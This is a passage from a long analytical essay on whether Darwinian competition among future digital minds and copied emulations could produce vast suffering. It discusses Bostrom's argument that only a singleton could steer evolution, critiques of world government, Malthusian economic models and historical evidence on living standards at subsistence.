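Carlsmith considers a harsher case, in which selection constantly favours agents that value power and growth for their own sake, and suggests that even this world might contain some of what people value. Its inhabitants would be intelligent and perhaps conscious, and they would have to keep learning. They might also keep adapting to one another, as species in an ecosystem do, which would make their world more varied than a universe filled with identical paperclips.

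He finds other hopes less convincing. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he thinks that connection is harder to defend. Some people believe that beauty is simply good function, as in a gazelle. He answers that missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only okay. Love might survive to some extent because cooperation is useful, but he says "people aren't nice to the weak". The general difficulty is that two things that usually occur together can stop doing so under strong selection for only one of them.

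The things Carlsmith thinks most likely to survive are therefore the least relevant to suffering. A world could be full of knowledge, variety and consciousness and still be miserable. Pleasure and love would make it less miserable, but he doubts they would survive. He suggests that people might feel about such a world as they feel about nature today, which people disagree about, and he adds that it would still have wars. He thinks we shouldn't simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it would plausibly be very bad.

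A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that markets make people compete to satisfy one another's preferences. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to the preferences of those who can pay. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could make excellent trades without making anyone better off in a sense he cares about.

### Minds with nothing to bargain with

Tomasik had accepted part of Millidge's argument years earlier. Tomasik expects reciprocal altruism among powerful agents to persist and even grow, because cooperation helps them succeed. But he sees no comparable reason to expect compassion for those who can neither return a favour nor retaliate. His examples are animals and "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that may be able to suffer. Tomasik thinks concern for the powerless will probably fade if Hanson is right that Malthusian conditions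 will return.

Repeated dealings don't help such minds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cheat ends up worse off because the victim refuses to cooperate afterwards, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1 in each later round. If the victim can't refuse, the exploiter gets 5 every time, for a total of 5/(1 − w), which is more than the 3/(1 − w) from mutual cooperation however likely they are to meet again. Being numerous doesn't help such minds either, because even a trillion subroutines with no power add nothing to a coalition. Seventy agents can together restrain one that holds 30% of the world's power when each of the seventy holds 1%.

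This is especially serious for suffering risks because most of the likely victims have little or no bargaining power. They include stolen copies, damaged copies from experiments, and animals. A society could meet all six of Millidge's conditions among its citizens and still contain astronomical numbers of such minds. Better cooperation might help the citizens create more of them, as human cooperation made factory farming possible.

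Several people raised similar objections in the discussion of Millidge's talk. One saw no reason to be confident that cooperation among machines would include humans, or machines able to experience anything. This person noted that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another argued that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He said that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but that the result depends on the circumstances. Cooperation might emerge in many competitive societies without including humans or matching what we consider good. Someone also pointed out that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

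Some powerless minds would have better protection than others. Hanson expects the theft of em copies to provoke great moral outrage and charitable efforts. This is plausible because any em could become a victim, and copies of the same person who were still free could campaign for the stolen one. No em has to fear becoming a subroutine or a chicken, so subroutines and chickens would depend on powerful agents who cared about them without expecting anything in return, such as the patient altruists Christiano hopes will last.

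Ending competition wouldn't necessarily protect them either. Tomasik suggests that a society without it might still run simulations of Darwinian life, or algorithms that suffer as they learn. On the whole, he would still be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, because there would be less pressure to make minds learn as fast as possible.

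## Whether only a single world authority could stop it

Bostrom's 2004 paper offers a more deliberate remedy than patience or cooperation. People would decide what competition rewards. He argues that only a singleton could do this.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom's reasoning comes down to six steps.

1. If nothing limits competition, eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and do things for their own sake, lose out to agents who don't.
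2. Nobody can prevent every such competitor from arising.
3. The only other remedy is to change what pays, so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least part of the economy.
4. A free market won't bring this about, so it takes taxes, subsidies or bans.
5. A power that adopts these policies while it has rivals becomes less productive than they are, and eventually loses to them.
6. Only an order without outside rivals can therefore keep the policies going.

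Bostrom says we have no strong reason for or against expecting unchecked competition to have this effect, and asks what would follow if it did. He also rejects the idea that the winners would deserve their victory, since a plague that killed every mammal would prove the germs fitter without making the result good.

Preventing accidental changes looks fairly easy, because software can check copies for errors, and engineers could encrypt the controls of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would break it. But dangerous types can also develop during ordinary life. Ems who share mental modules might produce combinations that nobody foresaw, or someone might grow up, or read something persuasive, and decide that leisure is a waste of time. Preventing this might take a society that allows no enhancement, experiment or reorganization, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.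 Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the starting population.

Even very good screening would only delay the problem. Suppose that a million of a society's billion minds are dangerous and that its tests catch 99.9% of them, leaving 1,000. If their number doubles every year, they reach a billion in 20 years. Bostrom therefore gives only a supporting role to preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

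Laws and customs already affect which ways of life spread, so changing the incentives deliberately would not be entirely new. Bostrom assumes that outsourcing one's thinking is the most efficient way to do many jobs. If that is right, a ban would be crude and wasteful. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource where the benefit is greatest.

Such a tax could be small. Suppose that eudaemonic agents hold a fraction e of all resources and grow d percentage points more slowly than everyone else, who grow at a rate g. A tax that takes a fraction t of the others' holdings each period, and passes it on, keeps the shares constant when both groups grow equally fast:

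g − t = (g − d) + t(1 − e)/e, so t = d × e

With a gap of one percentage point, eudaemonic agents need a tax of 0.5% per period if they hold half of everything, but only 0.01% if they hold 1%.

Bostrom would tax the eudaemonic agents' competitors rather than eliminate them. Many would be harmless or useful, and robots without feelings might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more, even as their share fell. This is a sensible way to preserve something valuable, but it may not prevent suffering. If the taxed workers were miserable, a contented minority could live securely forever, partly on the tax, while the misery continued. Helping the workers would require rules about how they live, but Bostrom's policies mostly concern ownership.

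A single country could adopt all these policies, but selection would then act between countries. Suppose two countries start out equal. One grows by 5% a period, while the other grows by only 4.5% because it steers its own evolution. The second country has 38% of their combined resources after 100 periods and less than 1% after 1,000 periods, or under three years if a period is a day. Bostrom adds that the mere prospect of such competition might lead a country to drop its policies before it lost anything.

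The strength of this step depends on how much steering slows growth. If it lowered growth only to 4.999%, the second country would still hold 49.8% of the total after 1,000 periods. Shulman's reply about settling space relies on a disadvantage that small. Bostrom's argument requires a substantial one, which follows from his assumption that the eudaemonic way of life is much less productive.

### Why not leave it to the market

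Governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves. People who value a life with art and friendship can spend their own money on it. Bostrom gives three reasons why private spending might not be enough.

One threat to eudaemonic agents is theft. They could rob their rivals too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they take because they are less productive. Even perfect protection of property would cover only what somebody already owns, so the cosmic commons would still go to whoever expanded fastest.

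Another problem is that owners' values change. If 1% of eudaemonic agents lost their taste for that life in each generation, and nobody moved in the other direction, 37% would remain after 100 generations and fewer than 1% after 500. Bostrom suggests that anyone about to alter their own mind first copy themselves and give the copy authority to reverse the alteration if it disapproves. This would work well against a sudden change but less well against a slow one, because each new overseer would be a copy of someone who had already changed a little.

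The last is free-riding. Suppose a million people each value the survival of eudaemonic life at 100, and a fund could secure it if each paid 10. Everyone would gain 90. But if each payment raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth only 0.0001 to the person who makes it, so they all keep their money and the fund fails.

For suffering risks, free-riding is the most important of the three. People who would hate the distant future to be full of misery get what they want if others prevent it, so they are also tempted to leave the work to others. Theft matters less, since the minds most at risk may have no property to lose.

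### An alliance that nobody can leave

Bostrom also asks whether competition might end without anyone planning it. He imagines a general war over resources in which eudaemonic agents wouldn't all be on one side, because alliances would form and shift for many reasons. When two species live on the same resource, the less efficient one usually dies out, but animals can't negotiate. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, and prove it by letting others scan their minds or control their motives.

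If so, the coalitions would compete to recruit anyone who hadn't yet taken a side. Some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win, and it could not go back on them. The survivors would then be permanently safe. Bostrom thinks this is a wasteful and dangerous way to reach peace, given the spending on weapons, the casualties and the chance that somebody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The winning coalition would be a singleton anyway, so he would rather create one without the war.

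The coalitions in this story compete only for useful allies, so the eventual peace might last permanently without ever freeing any powerless minds that its members kept in their factories.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is far wider than world government, so the conclusion is not necessarily a case for one. His 2005 note says that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together count as a singleton. So would a moral code that told its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could detect cheats, everyone else would gain by joining. On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

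With that definition, "only a singleton could control evolution" is nearly true by definition, because any arrangement that achieved the required coordination everywhere would count as a singleton. If a critic proposed a network of treaties with inspections and penalties, stable enough to last for millions of years, Bostrom could agree that it would work and call it a singleton.

The claim still has substance, because it implies that one virtuous country could not solve the problem for itself, that secure property would not be enough, and that a treaty would fail if members could leave whenever it benefited them. The authority would also have to be stable internally. Even an alliance with no outside enemies could produce a faction that grew faster than the rest and overthrew it, so Bostrom expects the alliance to regulate its members' evolution.

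The argument would show that a world government is needed only if no treaty, shared code or convergence of values could do the same job, and Bostrom doesn't claim that. On his definitions, a world government is neither necessary nor sufficient for a singleton. He says that a singleton could be a fairly minimal structure that hardly disturbs its inhabitants' lives. A government that ruled only the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

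Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an arrangement in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code wherever the probe settled. The code would require settlers to respect property and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. Otherwise, they could govern themselves as they liked, so the arrangement is far from a government in the usual sense. The enforcers would act on the spot, because punishing a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years.

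This plan would ask little of people, but its enforcers would need great power. The AI in each star system would have to be too powerful for anyone there to challenge, and it would probably have to watch every large industrial site and audit how the inhabitants used their computers. Forethought acknowledges that a fault shared by all the enforcers would endanger every settled system, while giving them different designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the narrow code. So even if "singleton" doesn't mean world government, some of the usual fears about world government still apply.

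### The dangers of a world without rivals

Bostrom says his argument doesn't settle what anyone should do now, because even if a singleton is the only escape, working towards one today could raise the risk of a permanent global oppressive regime. His 2005 note lists what limits the damage when a single state goes bad. Other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of happier neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have no other states around it to provide these checks. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason, but that doesn't help if the singleton is bad from the start.

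Caplan has developed this worry furthest, in a chapter on totalitarianism for a book that Bostrom co-edited. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last. Hitler's fell to its enemies in under thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

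Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let promising officials learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those officials see abroad weakens their faith. A world government would remove that dilemma, because there would be no other countries. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

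Emulation, the technology that makes the Malthusian argument most pressing, would also strengthen his case, because it would remove what has most reliably ended tyrannies. A ruler who could run as software would not have to die, and a regime could restore its officials from tested copies made before their loyalty had time to drift.

In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. That figure takes into account that a world government may never form. If the chance of one forming is 50%, his estimate implies a 10% chance that it would become a lasting tyranny, and if the chance is only 20%, the implied risk is 25%. Someone deciding whether to create a world government should use these higher numbers. Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday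 could become the reason for uniting the world, and that unification might be the greater threat.

A thousand years of terror on Earth would be among the worst events in history, but it might not be large enough to count as a suffering risk. It would count as one if the regime also controlled the copying of minds or the settlement of space.

An essay from the Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet". That is a serious loss for anyone able to move. But farmed animals and parts of computer programs can't emigrate, so rivalry between states gives them little protection. Their best hope in a divided world is that one state adopts better rules and others copy it, which a world government could prevent.

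### Decay, bans and early suppression

Hanson worries about stagnation as well as tyranny. His Overcoming Bias essay *Will World Government Rot?* compares systems that keep improving with systems that decay. Biospheres and industries with many firms tend to improve, while single organisms age, old firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Large software systems become harder to change as each fix ties their parts more closely together, until their owners throw them away and start again. Law has a similar problem, and the Roman emperor Justinian had to have a whole legal code simplified. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

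These are analogies, and he leaves the question open. But the comparison with firms is worrying, because an industry survives the decay of its old firms when new ones replace them, and there would be no other government to replace a world government. Decay also makes a permanent tyranny less likely, but for Bostrom's purposes that is only partly good news. If the authority decayed after people had spread through space, it would leave many separate powers too far apart to make a new agreement, and the competition would start again.

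In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson predicts that people will try a stronger world government soon and that it will probably go badly. He expects it to inspire less loyalty because it would have no outside enemies, and to promise more than it could deliver. He advises even those who want one in the long run to improve the methods of government first. This advice is in tension with his account of the race to space, in which any agreement has to come before colonists are too far away to control. The two are compatible if that race is still distant, but copying minds might leave much less time.

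Better methods of governing could also make a world government more dangerous. Hanson has long promoted futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is good at pursuing bad goals. If it aimed to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival as a comfortable population shrank towards extinction.

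Hanson also expects a world government to be tempted to forbid settlement of other stars. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a government that had controlled population growth, economic competition and value drift would see that independent colonies could undo that control. One escape would be enough, and if a million colonies each had a one in a million chance of breaking away, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%. Banning colonies would be simpler than policing them, but it would leave civilization at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had never stopped expanding, which Hanson expects in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to such aliens, but guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

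Much of Hanson's fear here is that the future will be small. Someone who regards unborn happy people as a great loss will share that fear, but someone mainly concerned with suffering may not, because a civilization that stays around one star, or dies out in comfort, contains far fewer potential victims than one that fills galaxies. This reassurance does not extend to the danger of totalitarianism.

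Carlsmith raises the different problem of what an authority would have to do to potential rivals such as Locusts, who have no interest in a treaty. He compares an authority that suppressed them early to Cronus, the god in Greek myth who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such an authority would be acting on a forecast against agents that hadn't yet done any harm, and it could make the same forecast about reformers. Carlsmith also warns that people who call for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it, but they might get tyranny, incompetence or something like a medieval guild that keeps out anyone who would do the job better.

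Even a single world authority might not be able to stop selection, which acts on firms, ideas and habits as well as on whole agents. Carlsmith asks whether an authority would have to shut down all of it. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where Locusts are concerned. He notes that an authority might need similar powers anyway to stop sadists from creating suffering on purpose, or to keep dangerous technology away from reckless people. Stopping sadists is a reason for anyone worried about suffering to want some authority, whether or not the claims about evolution are right.

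### Suffering without competition

A singleton that avoided all these dangers and ended the competition would have the power to prevent mass suffering, but it would still need a reason to use that power. Tomasik thinks ending competition probably wouldn't end suffering, partly because pain helps animals learn. Pain evolved along with learning, Tomasik explains, because it changes an animal's motives so that it avoids the same harm in future. If suffering helps minds learn quickly, a unified civilization that wanted quick learners would have a reason to create it even without rivals.

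Bostrom's own account gives this some support. He mentions that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, to increase its internal diversity. If the variants could feel, a singleton that was supposed to control selection would be subjecting sentient beings to it, and might discard many minds to get the variety that protects it against stagnation.

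Calculation can sometimes replace trial and error completely, as Tomasik shows with a small example. To find the value of x that makes 2 + x − x² as large as possible, one could try thousands of values and keep the best, or set the slope, 1 − 2x, to zero and get x = 1/2 directly. An authority with no rivals could take the time to look for methods like this, even slow ones, wherever trial and error might hurt somebody, whereas a group facing competition would fall behind if it stopped to look. This is a good reason to share Tomasik's greater hope for a future without Darwinian competition, but it applies only to an authority that cares whether its experiments cause suffering. One that wanted to run the simulations of Darwinian life that Tomasik fears could do so without opposition.

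A rule against suffering would also have to last as long as there were minds to protect. Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of one another's reach, because a catastrophe in one could no longer spread to the rest. It concedes that this would do nothing about suffering, which can be terrible without spreading. It estimates that the vast majority of all lives might come after that point.

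## Would incomes fall to subsistence, and how bad is life there?

The main economic reason for wanting a remedy as drastic as a world authority is the prediction that copied minds would multiply until they were poor. Economists have tested the original prediction, which was about humans, on evidence from the year 1 to the nineteenth century. It describes most of that period fairly well, but incomes fell back to subsistence much more slowly than the simplest model implies.

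### The Malthusian model

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, start from a formula for total output:

Y = (AX)^α × L^(1−α)

Here L is the number of workers, X is the amount of land, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much production depends on land. Dividing by L gives income per worker:

y = (AX/L)^α

Adding workers to the same land therefore lowers what each one produces. The model also needs a rule for population. Parents spend a fraction γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so an adult raises γy/ρ children (the model gives each child one parent). The population stays the same size when that number is 1, which happens at an income of

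y* = ρ/γ

The population grows above this income and shrinks below it. Neither A nor X appears in the formula, so better technology and more land can't raise income in the long run.

Suppose α is ½ and 100 workers each earn 1, the income at which the population stays constant. A discovery then makes technology four times as good.

| Time | Workers | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 1.00 |
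| Just after it | 100 | 2.00 |
| One generation later | 200 | 1.41 |
| Two generations later | 283 | 1.19 |
| Four generations later | 367 | 1.04 |
| In the long run | 400 | 1.00 |

The discovery doubles incomes at first, but in the end it only produces four times as many people who live as their ancestors did.

"Subsistence" in this model is the income at which people just replace themselves, which can be well above the minimum for survival. If a child costs 10 and parents spend a tenth of their income on children, the population stops growing at an income of 100, and parents keep 90 for themselves. If they spend a fifth, it stops growing at 50, and they keep 40. A Malthusian society can therefore be comfortable if children are expensive or people don't want many. Copying makes new minds cheap, and selection favours whoever spends the most on making them, so neither condition would hold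 in an economy of copied minds.

### Density and income before 1500

If the model is right, countries with better land and technology should have had more people per square kilometre in the past, but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population figures from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and incomes from the economist Angus Maddison. As a stand-in for technology, they used how long ago people in each country took up farming, because early farmers got a head start in writing, metalwork and transport.

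Only 31 countries had income figures for 1500. Among them, countries that had been farming for 1% longer had 1.34% more people per square kilometre, but incomes only 0.16% higher. Countries whose land was 1% more productive had 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher incomes. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Something else might have caused both early farming and dense population, so Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. These species influenced when farming began but, they argue, had no other effect on density thousands of years later. Using them made the estimated effect of early farming on density larger. They also found that where technology advanced most between 1000 BCE and the year 1, density rose over the next thousand years while incomes hardly moved, so permanent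 features such as climate can't explain the whole pattern.

The result for land is firmer than the result for farming dates. Allowing for the usual margin of error, 1% better land raised population density by more than 0.25%, while its effect on income was below 0.1%. For farming dates, the margins of error are so wide that the ranges for density and income overlap.

The population figures are also much less reliable than they look. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth century, but gave estimates anyway. In some places they seem to have guessed the population from the kind of economy they thought a region had, which could build the Malthusian result into the data. Where the atlas covers only a large region, Ashraf and Galor gave every modern country in it the same density, so roughly three-quarters of their countries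 in Africa and the Americas are not independent observations. Because these errors in density aren't random, they could bias Ashraf and Galor's estimates as well as make them less precise.

Maddison's income estimates raise a similar concern. If he assumed that ancient people lived near subsistence, his estimates would look flat whatever had really happened. He denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor got similar results from checks designed to detect such an assumption. Some writers instead judge early living standards by the share of people living in towns, which rose and fell in Europe for centuries at a time. Ashraf and Galor answer that a technologically advanced country would have more towns because it was more densely populated, even if its people were no richer.

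### How slowly incomes fell back

England has better records. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) compare wages with population there from 1250 to 1860. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. They estimate zero productivity growth before 1600.

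This fits the model, but the recovery took far longer than the few generations in the worked example. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so replacing half of the people lost in a plague took more than a century. Deseau's *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (2023) finds that incomes in a large set of countries typically took about 120 years to return halfway to their old level, though Spain took less than 50. Earlier research, which Deseau disputes, put the figure at 10 to 30 years.

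When population responds this slowly, steady progress can keep people above subsistence for a long time. From 1600 to 1800, English productivity grew by about 2% a decade. If land has a weight of one half in production, as Deseau assumes for England, the population has to grow by 4% a decade to cancel that gain. On the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, it would grow that fast only if incomes were about 1.6 to 2.5 times the level at which the population stays constant. Incomes would remain that high for as long as productivity kept growing at the same rate.

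Copied minds would probably not get such a long reprieve. Deseau counts 25 years as a generation and calculates a halfway time of 112 years for England, or about four and a half generations. If software copied itself once a month and responded to income as weakly as the medieval English did, those generations would take less than five months.

### The dream time

Income per head has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries. Technology improved faster, and steam power reduced the land needed to produce energy, so extra workers lowered wages less than before. People in rich countries also began to have fewer children, the opposite of the model's rule.

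Hanson regards the modern era of rising incomes as a brief exception. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he predicts that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence if they are as free to have children as we are, because income can't outgrow population forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10^3010. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes the same point more cautiously. If there is any limit to the wealth that people can get from fixed resources, growth in income per head must stop, and the modern era may be an interlude between two Malthusian periods.

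These arguments give good reason to expect economic growth to end, but it doesn't follow that people will then become poor. A population that stopped growing at the same time could stay rich indefinitely. Whether it would stay rich depends on how many children people want and whether they pass that preference on.

### Will large families take over?

In *Dreamtime Drift*, written about 15 years after the first essay, Hanson again points to groups like the Hutterites, who grow much faster than the rich societies around them. If such a group makes up one in 10,000 of a population, its couples have nine children each, and a third of the children leave, the group triples every generation. In a little over two centuries, it is as large as the whole population was at the start. As with the Quiverfull families, it would shrink if too many children left.

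Commenters debated this below Wei Dai's forum post *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), which lists ways humanity might avoid subsistence. One reader suspected that many children of such groups would leave, because having a small family pays off within one's own lifetime. Dai added that new ideas that draw people away from raising children can appear at any time and spread quickly. Another reader replied, much as Bostrom does, that in the very long run people would evolve to get around such obstacles.

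A third reader compared society to a body. Any cell could gain by dividing without limit, but signals stop healthy cells from doing so, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't respond to them. A society might hold back runaway breeding in a similar way if it added new controls faster than people evolved to escape them. The reader noted that this would be a weak kind of singleton. Bodies also often fail to keep cancer away, even though they only have to do so for some decades.

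Hanson's argument seems right for a free society that lasts long enough, because even a weakly inherited wish for children can have a large effect over hundreds of generations. It is a poor guide to the next few centuries because culture could change many times in that period. Copied minds make the question less important, since a few willing copiers are enough to start the growth.

A reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009) accepts the prediction but argues that it is less bad than it sounds. In its view, our descendants would care more about children than we do, but nobody would force them to work day and night to feed a family, and anyone who wanted a different life could still afford it. In the example where people earn 50 and spend a fifth of it on children, someone who has none lives on 50 instead of 40. That gives a human a real choice, but it would mean much less to a copied mind. If copies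 cost almost nothing to make and wages only cover the hardware, giving up copies saves almost nothing.

### Ways out

Dai lists six cases in which incomes might stay above subsistence.

| Case | What keeps incomes up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One power limits population everywhere | It needs control of the whole world |
| Strong security | Groups limit their own numbers and keep outsiders out | Groups that don't limit their numbers stay poor |
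| Non-human capital | Nations that raise too many people and build too few machines lose power | The best mix might still leave most people poor |
| Unlimited growth | Physics, or the nature of value, allows wealth to grow forever | Wealth also has to grow faster than population |
| Selfish memes | Ideas spread by diverting effort from raising children | Evolution favours people who resist them |
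| Recurring disasters | War, disease or hostile aliens keep numbers down | The survivors are richer because others died |

Hanson replied that strong security could make the typical person rich in countries that limited their population, but not in the world as a whole. Dai agreed that most countries would also have to adopt limits, but pointed out that without strong security every country would have to. Hanson dismissed the argument about capital by telling Dai to learn more growth theory. Another reader guessed he meant that people with a lot of capital would still spend almost all the proceeds on reproduction.

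To allow unlimited growth, one reader suggested sending surplus people to newly created universes. Hanson answered that this might just give each new universe a population at subsistence. Another reader thought the idea would work if settlers could exploit the new universes, and create more of them, faster than they reproduced.

In 2026, Dai reviewed the list and found most of the cases without a singleton neither very plausible nor very attractive. In terms of suffering risk, the least attractive case is surely the one that relies on repeated disasters.

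Copying also allows a remedy that is hard to apply to human families. Bostrom suggests that anyone who creates a mind should have to support it, and this could become a rule that every new mind receives its own capital. Suppose a mind costs 1 a year to run and capital earns 5% a year. An endowment of 20 would just cover the running cost, while an endowment of 100 would provide five times that amount for life. The number of minds could then grow only as fast as people saved enough to endow them. But somebody who ignored the rule could run five minds at subsistence for the price of one comfortable mind, so the rule would have to apply wherever minds could run.

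### Poor workers and rich owners

Hanson expects the owners of what copies need to grow rich while wages stay low. The simple wage formula that Bouscasse and colleagues use to introduce their work on England shows how this could happen:

W = (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the wage, L is the number of workers, and Z is a fixed resource, which was land in medieval England and might be energy or materials in an economy of copied minds. A again stands for technology, but here doubling it doubles output directly. If a copy costs h to run, investors keep adding copies as long as W is higher than h. They stop when

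L = Z × ((1−α)A/h)^(1/α)

With α at ½, doubling A quadruples the number of workers and brings the wage back to h. Total output also quadruples, and half of it goes to whoever owns Z. If the number of owners hasn't changed, each owner earns four times as much, while each worker earns the same wage as before. Humans competing for the same jobs would do even worse than the copies, because a wage that pays for a computer's electricity may not buy a person's food.

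Wages fall much more slowly if production hardly depends on the fixed resource. A thousandfold increase in workers cuts the wage by 97% if α is ½, but by only 29% if α is 1/20. If wages start at ten times the running cost, they fall to that cost once there are 100 times as many workers in the first case, and 10^20 times as many in the second. Energy or raw materials would probably become scarce long before then and push α up. Still, an economy that stays rich for longer could contain far more minds by the time it becomes poor.

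The gap between workers and owners also affects what counts as a Malthusian outcome. Hanson told Dai that he was mostly predicting median income, because theory is clearer about medians than averages. Dai objected that one individual might hold half the world's income while everyone else lived at subsistence. The average would then be twice the subsistence level, and the owner could use the money to protect a great deal, such as wild nature. For suffering risks, the median better measures how most minds live, but the average indicates whether anyone could afford to help them.

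Secure property keeps owners rich only if they limit the number of their heirs. Suppose a family's estate could support a thousand times as many people as the family has members. If the estate grew by 2% a year and the family by 3%, the family would fall to subsistence after about 700 years. If the owner could instead copy itself and gave every copy an equal share, the copies would fall to subsistence after their number had doubled ten times.

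### What life at subsistence is like

Some people with very little money are satisfied with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Many belonged to Indigenous groups, and they lived largely by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period, and at most sites the estimated income was less than $1,000 per person a year. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 on average, with site averages ranging from 5.1 to more than 8.

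By comparison, no country with an output of less than $4,500 per person scored above 5.5 in the 2022 *World Happiness Report*. Its respondents place their lives on an imaginary ladder, which tends to produce lower answers than a question about satisfaction, by about one point on average in the latest surveys. Subtracting one point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still higher than the score of any of those poor countries, although the difference between the questions seems to be larger where incomes are low.

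Wealth explained some of the variation in satisfaction among the people Galbraith and colleagues interviewed, but their village explained much more. Other research links satisfaction to family, trust, freedom and contact with nature, none of which has to cost money. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral. People often gave no detailed reason for being satisfied, but in all three societies, some who explained their answers mentioned health.

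Having little money is different from living at the Malthusian limit. A family with good fishing and spare land may eat well on almost no cash, but in a Malthusian population, growth has already used up the spare land. Surveys also include only people who are alive. If hunger and disease limit the population by killing children, the adults in a village can be contented even though infant mortality is very high.

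Skeletons suggest that people's health often got worse after they took up farming, which competition may have forced them to do. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 separate analyses found that height fell, in populations from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. In some regions, height stayed the same or increased. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. According to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, several studies also found more signs of poor nutrition and infection in the bones of early farmers than in foragers' bones.

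But a smaller body doesn't always mean a worse life. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that the bodies of early farmers in the central Mediterranean may have put energy into fighting disease or having more children instead of growing. The second possibility is close to the Malthusian story, in which extra food leads to more people. It would explain how farmers could spread while their health got worse, but we can't tell from bones whether they enjoyed their lives less than foragers did.

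The survey and the skeletons are consistent, because people can be stunted and often ill and still say that life is good. Those who say so may also have lost several brothers and sisters. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that poverty by itself makes human life miserable, but it doesn't show that life at the Malthusian limit was worth living for most people born into it, especially those who died young.

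Neither kind of evidence can show how digital minds would feel. If Hanson is right that poor ems need not go hungry or fall ill, their poverty could be gentler in that respect than any humans have known. But much of what seems to make poor people satisfied is free, and it might not be for an em. An em would need computing power to spend time with family or in a forest, and if its wages only covered its running costs, it would have to earn that time by working or go without it. Galbraith and colleagues mention the idea that human emotions evolved when everyone had few possessions, so people may not need wealth to be happy. A faithful copy of a human brain would inherit that capacity for contentment, but a mind designed from scratch might not.

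## Does selection for output make minds suffer?

Poverty alone wouldn't determine how digital workers feel, because whoever edits a mind can change its feelings without changing its circumstances. If competition selects which minds multiply, the workers' welfare depends on which feelings go with high output. The most productive workers might suffer, enjoy their work, or feel nothing. An economy of 10^25 workers could be equally rich in all three cases, but the first would be a catastrophe, the second would be close to a paradise, and the third would contain no one who could benefit or suffer.

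The answer could also differ from job to job. With that many workers, an astronomical number would suffer even if only a rare kind of job were done best by workers in pain.

### Which moods make a worker productive

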